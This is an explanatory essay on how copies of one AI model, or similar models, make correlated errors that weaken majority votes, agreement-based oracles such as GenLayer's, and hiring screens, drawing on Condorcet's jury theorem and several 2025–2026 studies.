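# How sharing one AI model weakens majority votes, peer prediction and Schelling-point oracles

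## How a crowd of reporters produces a verdict, and what independence adds

Many institutions settle questions of fact by asking several sources and accepting the answer most of them give. Courts use juries, and companies that need labelled data pay several people to label the same item. Increasingly, the sources are language models, programs that can answer questions because they have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

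A *reporter* is a person or AI model whose answer such a system collects and then combines with or compares to the answers of others. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, known from a source other than the reporters, such as a certified election count. Ground truth is often missing, late or expensive, so these systems have to use agreement among reporters instead. Agreement is a good substitute only if the reporters are unlikely to agree on a false answer, which depends on how independent their errors are.

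GenLayer, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) whose validators run language models, settles contracts by a vote of this kind. Its founder gave DL News the example of a bet on who won an election, where the network picks five computers, one proposes an answer, and the other four check it. Suppose the bet is about a mayoral race in a small city, and all five operators run the same language model. An early news story named the wrong winner, and this model tends to treat such stories as final. The first computer proposes the losing candidate. The other four, with no contact between them, put the question to the same model, get the same name and approve the false result unanimously. Anyone may appeal, and GenLayer then brings in a new, larger set of validators, but if those run the same model too, they will very probably repeat the error.

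Nobody in this story colluded or broke a rule. GenLayer's documentation describes validators with diverse models, and with real diversity the outcome might well have been different. But operators choose their own models, so the validators are only as diverse as those choices. The five validators here share a *base model*, the trained network from which people make copies, differently prompted instances and fine-tuned versions. A *fine-tune* is a version that someone has trained further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to handle legal questions.

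### Condorcet's theorem and Galton's ox

The mathematical case for counting votes goes back to the jury theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. GenLayer cites the theorem, and according to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), researchers who study voting among language models overwhelmingly frame their work in its terms.

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and a group that decides by majority. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, it has two conditions:

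- Independence: whether one voter is right has no statistical bearing on whether any other voter is right.
- Competence: every voter is right with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is greater than one half.

If both hold, the probability of a correct majority rises as the (odd) number of voters $N$ grows, and it approaches 1. The probability itself is a sum over all the ways in which more than half of the votes can be right:

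$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k>N/2} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

With $p = 0.6$, a single voter is right 60% of the time, while a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With many votes, the share that are correct settles close to $p$, and since $p$ is above one half, the majority is very likely to be correct. If $p$ is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

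The standard illustration for numerical estimates is a competition at a livestock show in the west of England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's working papers to correct the median to 1,208 pounds and the true weight to 1,197. The mean guess was exactly the true weight.

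About half of the guesses missed by 35 pounds or more. The standard deviation was roughly 62 pounds, and the average of 787 independent guesses with that spread should typically land within two or three pounds of the value they scatter around. An exact hit was therefore partly luck, and one contest can't prove much. But it does show how averaging lets guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. If every entrant had copied from the same butcher's table, and that table ran 40 pounds heavy, the average would also have been 40 pounds too heavy, however many people entered.

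### What correlated errors do to a vote

Votes cast by secret ballot can still be dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the same causes can affect voters who never influence each other. Jurors hear the same witnesses, think in the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so more likely that the other jurors got it wrong too.

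The usual measure of this dependence is the pairwise error correlation, $\rho$. Let $X_i$ equal 1 when reporter $i$ is right and 0 when reporter $i$ is wrong, and let every reporter be right with probability $p$. Then for two reporters $i$ and $j$

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both right}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Independent reporters have $\rho = 0$. Reporters who are always right together and wrong together have $\rho = 1$. (The number is the same if one counts errors instead of correct answers.)

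To see what $\rho$ costs, take the variance of the share of correct votes. Each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of different reporters contributes a covariance of $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Adding these up and dividing by $N^2$ gives

$$\text{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\rho\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

An average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes would have variance $p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

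$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ without exceeding it. The correction comes from survey research, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated answers from a language model. If some pairs of reporters are more alike than others, the formula still holds with the average pairwise correlation. Even at $\rho = 0.1$, no crowd is worth more than ten independent votes, and Bay and Yearick calculate that the hundredth reporter adds less than a hundredth of a vote.

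The formula measures variance, or how widely the share of correct votes scatters around its average. The verdict depends on whether that share ends up above one half, which is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) with a model that shows the difference, in which a jury has an "opinion leader" whose judgment every other juror copies with some probability. Suppose every juror, including the leader, is right 69% of the time, and each follower copies the leader in 30% of cases and otherwise judges alone. The correlation between two followers is only 0.09, so a very large jury has about 11 effective votes, and 11 independent voters of that accuracy would produce a correct majority 91% of the time. Yet when the leader is wrong, each follower is right with probability 0.7 × 0.69, or 48%, so the majority of a very large jury is wrong too.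 The jury is therefore right 69% of the time, as often as one person. If followers copied the leader in 25% of cases instead, each would be right 52% of the time when the leader was wrong, and a large enough jury would almost always be right.

Ladha (1992) replaced the single leader with correlations between every pair of voters, and later proved theorems in which more independence leads to better majority decisions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats language models as voters and assumes that a hidden, normally distributed factor pushes them all the same way. It shows that even with unlimited voters, the vote's error stays above zero for any positive correlation, and at perfect correlation it equals the error of a single voter.

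### Many samples from one model

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At every step it computes a score for each possible next word or word fragment and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then uses those probabilities to draw the next word or fragment at random. A complete answer produced this way is a *sample*. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature, so a low temperature favours the most likely continuation and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. A model's *modal answer* is the one it gives most often when asked the same question many times.

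Once the question is fixed, separate samples really are independent, because each draw uses fresh random numbers. Bay and Yearick checked this on a log of 500 competition mathematics problems that a small Llama model had answered 256 times each in five separate sessions. The correlation left within a single problem was about 0.0007. Across a whole set of questions, though, the same samples are heavily correlated, since all of them tend to do well on questions that suit the model and badly on questions that don't. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, write this correlation as

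$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that one sample is right on question $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_k$ over all questions.

In a made-up example, a model answers yes-or-no questions. Each sample is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the questions and 0.2 on the other 30%. Overall, a sample is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The variance of $p_k$ is 0.7 × 0.21² + 0.3 × 0.49² = 0.103, and dividing by 0.69 × 0.31 gives $\rho \approx 0.48$. So any number of samples is worth at most 1/0.48, or about 2.1, independent votes.

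| Votes | Effective votes | Majority of samples from the model | Majority of independent voters, each 69% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 71.2% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 71.1% | 82.3% |
| 9 | 1.9 | 70.5% | 88.8% |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 70.0% | 100% |

On the 70% of questions that suit the model, the majority of nine samples is correct more than 99.9% of the time. On the other 30%, the majority is correct only 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a single sample. Voting removes the model's occasional errors on questions it mostly gets right, but also its occasional correct answers on questions it mostly gets wrong. With these numbers the two effects nearly cancel, and after the first few samples, adding more makes the vote slightly less accurate.

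Samples can be fully independent given the question and still converge on a wrong answer. They converge on the modal answer, so the accuracy of an unlimited vote is the share of questions on which the modal answer is correct. The counterpart in jury theory is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem. It assumes that voters are independent given the facts that influence all of them, but that some of those facts are misleading. The accuracy of a very large jury then approaches the probability that the facts favor the correct answer, plus half the probability that they favor neither answer.

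The example also shows why 2.1 effective votes is not yet an accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, offer a conversion that treats the share of correct votes as normally distributed:

$$P(\text{majority correct}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For unlimited samples from the model above it gives 72%, quite close to the true 70%. But one can build other models with the same average accuracy and the same $\rho$, for which the formula must also give 72%. A model that is always right on 52% of questions, and right 36% of the time on the rest, ends at 52%, so voting costs it 17 points. Another, right 84% of the time on 82% of questions and never right on the remainder, climbs to 82%. The effective number of votes shows how much repetition is redundant.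 To predict the verdict one also needs to know how often the modal answer is right.

Measurements on real models resemble the example. Fortuna and Bertalanič had 13 openly available models of modest size answer five standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge in teams of up to 30 samples, and took the most common answer as the team's. Going from two samples to thirty raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Individual models had $\rho$ values from 0.64 to 0.93, which makes thirty samples worth between 1.07 and 1.53 votes. The theory's predictions, which assumed independence given the question, were within half a point of the observed accuracy on average.

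However, the prompts in that experiment asked for the answer before any reasoning, which probably makes samples more alike than necessary. Two of the 13 models reasoned first anyway. Their samples were less correlated, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of samples rose from one to thirty. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised one model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, $\rho$ fell and the correct answer appeared among the samples more often, but the vote's accuracy did not change because the additional variety went into different wrong answers.

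Voting works somewhat better on questions with many possible answers than on yes-or-no questions, because the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the errors scatter. In Bay and Yearick's log of competition problems, the small model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on 45%. At least one of the 256 samples was correct on 88%. The vote changed little after about the 64th sample. The gap between 45% and 88% consists of problems on which the model can produce the right answer but a vote will not select it.

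### Agreement without communication

Reporters can also agree because they are trying to. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the problem of two strangers who must meet in New York but cannot contact each other beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. A *focal point* is an answer that people or models converge on without communicating, because it stands out to all of them.

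Schelling explained the Grand Central answer in *Thomas Schelling*, an interview with Steelman (2005). He was teaching at Yale in the 1950s, when most students in New England attended men's or women's colleges. Couples met in New York, and their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Students he asked decades later almost never gave that answer. The station had been focal for people who shared a particular background. The idea of focal points had come to him on a drive across the country, when he and two friends wondered how they would find each other if they got separated in a strange town. Each thought about it alone for an afternoon, and all three picked the main post office, partly because they had all arranged to collect letters from home at post offices along the way.

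Schelling's problem has no correct meeting place, so the focal point does no harm. On a question of fact, however, the answer that stands out may be false. This matters wherever a system pays for agreement. Such systems include peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score a report by its statistical relation to other reports, and blockchain oracles modelled on SchellingCoin, which reward a reporter for matching the others. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* invokes both the jury theorem and Schelling points, but the jury theorem requires each reporter to answer from its own evidence, while a reward for matching gives each reporter a reason to answer whatever the others will answer. Both lead to the same answer as long as the truth is also the most obvious answer. For copies of one model, the obvious answer is the one the model gives most often, and a reporter can find it by asking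 its own model.

### Copies, fine-tunes and different models

How much of this applies to a given group of AI reporters depends on what they have in common. Copies of one model share everything, so the example with nine samples applies directly to them. Different instructions or evidence can still lead copies to different answers. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers in recordings of city council meetings by a majority vote of three classifiers, all built on one model but given different input. The paper cites Condorcet's theorem but notes that the independence condition fails. The vote was still right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier, because the different inputs led to different mistakes.

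Models fine-tuned from the same base share whatever fine-tuning left unchanged. Fine-tuning usually uses far less data than the original training and tends to focus on a task or a style of answering. Two such models, one fine-tuned for contract law and the other for customer service, would probably still give the same wrong date for an obscure battle. They may differ a good deal on questions close to what they were fine-tuned for.

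Separately trained models from different developers share no weights, but they learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers then train them towards similar ideas of a good answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, name shared training data, shared biases from the later training and shared cues in the prompt as reasons why several models settle on the same false rationale and outvote a correct minority. The correlation is lower than among copies of one model but far from zero. For five models of similar size from different developers, Fortuna and Bertalanič measured $\rho = 0.54$, or 1.6 effective votes out of five. The five-model mix that did best in their search had $\rho = 0.37$, or two effective votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also found two effective votes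 among nine different models that graded the same items.

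## Multiple-choice tests: how often models give the same wrong answer

Different models tend to fail on the same questions, which is why nine of them can amount to only two effective votes. A vote can still produce the right answer if the models that fail give many different wrong answers. Public multiple-choice tests let researchers measure how often this happens, because many models have taken the same tests. When two models both miss a question, researchers can check whether they chose the same wrong option.

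### Agreement where both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with answers from two public leaderboards that rank models by test score. The one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, has answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. Helm, run by Stanford University, has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For a third data set, the researchers had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves for comparison.

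Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models of a pair got wrong, because overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently still agree on at least 81% of questions, because both are usually right. For the résumés, which have no wrong options to count, they took the difference between each model's rating and the human one, and correlated these differences across models.

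Helm's questions have four options, so two models that each picked one of the three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. When two of the tested models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance level to 12.7%, and the models agreed 42.3% of the time on average. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

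Wrong votes therefore scatter much less than they would by chance. Suppose three models answer a four-option question and only one is right. The two wrong models outvote it if they choose the same answer, which would happen a third of the time by chance but happens roughly 60% of the time at Helm's average rate.

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed some 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87%). Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. By comparison, a Llama model that handles images and the text-only Llama model it appears to be built on gave the same wrong answer on 97% of their shared errors. A buyer who wanted two suppliers for diversity could have chosen text-unicorn and Palmyra, and the second vote would have added practically nothing.

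### What a shared base adds

Kim and colleagues ran a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. It estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement rate, holding the others fixed. The table shows predicted rates calculated from their coefficients.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Nothing known in common, average accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 |
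| Same company | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Same architecture | 0.47 | not recorded |
| Same company and architecture | 0.54 | not recorded |
| Nothing known in common, both one standard deviation more accurate | 0.45 | 0.74 |

A shared architecture adds 0.076 to the rate at which models agree on wrong answers, and a shared company adds 0.066 on Hugging Face and 0.022 on Helm. These increases are modest, and agreement is already far above chance without them, so buying from different companies removes only part of the problem.

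The 0.076 probably understates the effect of a shared base model, because two developers can use the same architecture (the design of a network) but train it separately. The two Llama models are a better guide to what happens when one model is developed from another. When both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

On Helm, accuracy matters more than whether two models come from the same company. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, have a predicted rate of 0.74. For two that are each one standard deviation less accurate than average, the predicted rate is still 0.52. A panel made up of each company's best model therefore makes fewer errors, but those errors coincide more often. The regression explains 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm, so pairs can differ considerably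 from its predictions, as text-unicorn and Palmyra do.

The résumé ratings are consistent with this. Errors by models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Being from the same company added 0.02 to the correlation, too little to distinguish from zero with only 190 pairs of models. In a test of numerical estimation, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

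### Similarity rises with capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. They started from error consistency, which compares the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong with the share expected from their accuracies. This measure counts two models that are always wrong as perfectly consistent, even if their wrong answers differ. It also uses only each model's top answer, so two models that give an option on a yes-or-no question 49% and 51% can count as disagreeing completely.

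Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. The observed agreement is the probability that two answers, one drawn from each model, are the same, averaged over the questions $x$ in the test $D$:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The expected agreement comes from two imaginary independent models. Each puts the same average probability on the correct option as the real model does, written $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has $m$ options,

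$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two models each put an average of 0.7 on the correct one of four options, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, then $\kappa_p$ = 0.12/0.48 = 0.25, which means their agreement is a quarter of the way from the level expected under independence to complete agreement. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

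Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both tests. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions. The paper also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. The models' answers came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent, and the Helm results are more independent confirmation.

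### Attractive wrong answers

Both measures assume that without any shared tendency, errors would fall evenly on all the wrong options. Test writers try to prevent an even spread by making wrong options tempting. If a share $q_a$ of all errors falls on wrong option $a$, two reporters who both err, independently of each other, choose the same wrong option with probability $\sum_a q_a^2$. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, that probability is 0.66, above the average on Helm. Attractive options alone could therefore, in principle, produce the whole result.

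Kim and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and that more accurate models may prefer them. A chemistry question in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows how this can happen. Four models from different families all gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The answer key listed 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in another unit.

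A majority vote fails whether the models choose the same wrong option because of the question or because of what they have in common. The objection does affect the remedy, since less similar models would help in the second case, but swapping one model for another won't help much in the first.

The objection is weakest against comparisons between pairs of models. All pairs on a leaderboard answer the same questions with the same tempting options, so those options can't easily explain why models with a shared architecture agree more than other models of equal accuracy. The objection is stronger against the effect of accuracy, because better models may be drawn to nearly correct answers, and errors in the answer key probably account for a larger share of their few remaining mistakes. For example, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes a science question to which all four models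 tested answered D, while the key listed B.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a baseline that accounts for some wrong options being more attractive than others. They had 38 models answer ten tests five times each. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how strongly errors concentrate on particular options. Agreement was still above the baseline, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

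Questions that are hard for every model push that figure up, because the baseline allows for tempting options but treats the two models' chances of erring as independent. Tieman and Markou note that their measure mixes failing together with choosing the same wrong answer. Their comparison of pairs is more convincing. They collected the models' replies to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how much sequential patterning the replies of two models shared. Excess agreement on the tests was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar replies and 0.086 for those with the least similar. The relationship held on all ten tests after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. So something about the models themselves, beyond the wording of the questions, appears to make them fail together.

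Models may also give the same wrong answer because they tend to pick the same answer letters. To account for this, Ding calculated how often GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models would match if each kept its usual mix of wrong letters. The expected rates were 31%, 38% and 27%, and the actual rates were 67%, 71% and 50%. But each comparison used only 12 to 15 questions, and the last difference could be due to chance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preference was the largest pattern shared by 24 models' errors beyond overall skill, though this result depended on one very small model. Letter preference is probably a minor factor among larger models.

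### Measurements on newer models

The leaderboard data are from 2025 or earlier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure averages over groups of very different sizes, so it isn't directly comparable with the pairwise 60% on Helm. Models resembled others of similar ability more than others from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

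The average model in this group was right 75% of the time. Fifteen independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, but the models' actual vote was correct on 84.3% of questions. That was well above the average model's accuracy but below the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone.

The *co-failure rate*, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, was 1.6%, or five questions. If the 15 models had erred independently, they would all have been wrong on about one question in three billion. But none of the five questions clearly shows a shared false belief. On two, the correct answer was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. A third required a document the models didn't have, and the last two were ambiguous or legally contested. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four models from different families were all wrong on six of 198 graduate-level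 science questions (four, excluding flawed questions) and on none of 530 mathematics problems. So it can be rare for every model in a varied group to be wrong, even where the majority often is.

Other 2026 results support this. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than chance on all three sets of facts it tested. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models that graded other models' answers were more accurate than openly available ones on one test, but shared more of their errors. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) studied judgments about texts, which have no correct answers. It found that excess agreement was 0.056 between two 2024 models and 0.178 between two 2026 models. I expect newer models to be right more often, but none of these results suggests that their remaining errors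 are becoming more independent.

### Monoculture in hiring

Similarity between models also matters when many organisations decide separately about the same person. In a *monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. The standard example is hiring, where one employer's rejection matters less if the next employer judges the applicant independently.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse even if it is more accurate than the evaluators it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

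If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the runner-up on a list that the first has already used. With its own ranking, it would sometimes disagree about the best candidate and get its own first choice, who is better on average than a runner-up. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm will therefore adopt it only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence. If the gain is just large enough, both firms adopt the algorithm, and each gains almost nothing from its own choice. But each is worse off because of its rival's choice, since a more accurate rival leaves weaker candidates behind. Under fairly general conditions, both would have hired better people if neither had used the algorithm.

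Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate screening by 20 firms that advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections were probably correct, because the résumés came from three occupational fields and all the firms were filling the same job.

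Data on real applicants show a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all with models that scored how applicants played online games, not with language models. It used 555 models for 1,746 positions, but very few applicants applied to two employers that used the same one. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, whereas four independent screenings at the average rejection rate would leave about 3% with none. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

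Part of this excess may reflect real differences between applicants, since independent evaluators would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at 108 large US firms without a common vendor, where rejections were consistent with independent decisions. But that experiment used invented résumés designed to be equally appealing, which removed most differences in quality.

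Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, object that such counts leave out the market. If the number of jobs is fixed and firms want to fill them all, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without a job. Under monoculture, an applicant with a high score gets offers from every firm and takes their favourite. Independent evaluations spread offers over more people, and more of them have to settle for a lower choice, so applicants do better on average under monoculture. Some strong applicants do worse, because one unlucky score leads every firm to reject them. Firms also do worse under monoculture. With many independent evaluations, a strong applicant is very likely to impress at least one firm, so the firms together hire nearly the best people available, provided that extreme errors are rare enough.

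Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with language models and found that applicants did get their best matches when all firms used the same model. Firms did best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy made up for the lost diversity.

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that the worry about exclusion mostly fails once the number of jobs is fixed, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a related model. The argument about fixed jobs does not apply to a vote on a question of fact, where nobody gains from a shared mistake as an applicant can when employers share one. Hedden and Raghavan do accept the objection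 that a single algorithm wastes the information that several different ones of similar quality would provide, and this objection applies to votes too. They add that one algorithm combining all of them could do at least as well as using them separately, though it is unclear whether firms could build one in practice.

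## Open-ended questions: how similar different models' answers are

Models could agree on multiple-choice tests partly because they all see the same tempting wrong options. Open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor or the name of a city, list no options and have thousands of acceptable replies, none more correct than the rest. If models still converge on one reply, that reply is a focal point, and their agreement is not evidence about the world.

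### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this convergence using queries from Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot. Each model answered a query 50 times, at a temperature of 1, with each draw limited to the most likely words that together hold 90% of the probability. The study covered more than 70 models, 25 of which appear in the main comparisons.

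To compare answers, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two answers with vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

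To measure repetition between models, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each query and picked out the 50 most similar. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, and from more than ten for some queries. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would have come from a single model.

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Each of the 25 models answered it 50 times. When Jiang and colleagues plotted embeddings of the answers in two dimensions, they saw a main cluster in which time was a river and a secondary one in which it was a weaver.

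### A dispute over the measurements

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged both the example and the measure of similarity. Instead of using embeddings, they had a language model read each metaphor about time and record what it compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and only 3.3% to weaving. The map didn't show this because its two dimensions lost too much of the variation in the data. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, they captured at most 41% of the variation.

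The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the corrected result is worse for an agreement scheme. If two metaphors were equally popular, a pair of reporters would match 50% of the time. In the fresh set, 85.1% of the answers that settled on a single metaphor used the river, so two of them drawn at random would both use it about 72% of the time.

However, answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which also included love, travel and the Internet. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that their labelling model could classify.

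Their more serious objection is to the baseline, which is the similarity between answers to unrelated queries. Those answers share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible answers to the *same* query will look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to one query that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity for such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same query exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some of the convergence is real, but much of the apparent similarity comes from answering the same question.

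The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer, so eight lies between the counts expected from fully separate and fully interchangeable models. They also could not find any human comparison in the original study. Many human writers might well compare time to a river too, as people have done since Heraclitus.

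Similarity scores can also overstate agreement. Two news summaries that differ only in the name of the election winner would probably score close to 1, but they are opposite answers in a vote. An average also hides how the answers are distributed. A mean similarity of 0.8 could come from one dominant answer with many rare alternatives, or from mild rewordings of a single idea. For a system that pays reporters to match, the useful measure is how often two reporters give the same answer, ignoring differences in spelling and phrasing.

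### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people recruited online and to seven models, each from a different developer. One test asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a fork. Another asks for a chain of words, each suggested by the last, and the third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Individual models were about as original as individual people, but the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were.

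| Test | Average distance between two models | Average distance between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Word chain | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a higher number means more variety. Both groups answered the same prompts, so the objection about unrelated queries does not apply. Style could still exaggerate the gap, since models tend to phrase their answers alike. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap narrowed to 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. Demanding bold, original answers and promising the model $200 for the top score raised the models' distance on the first test from 0.46 to 0.58, well short of the human figure.

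Some of the human participants may have used a chatbot, but that would probably have made their answers more alike and narrowed the gap between people and models. Wenger and Kenett also compared their participants with people who took the tests in person before chatbots were common, and found that answers in the two groups were broadly similar in variety.

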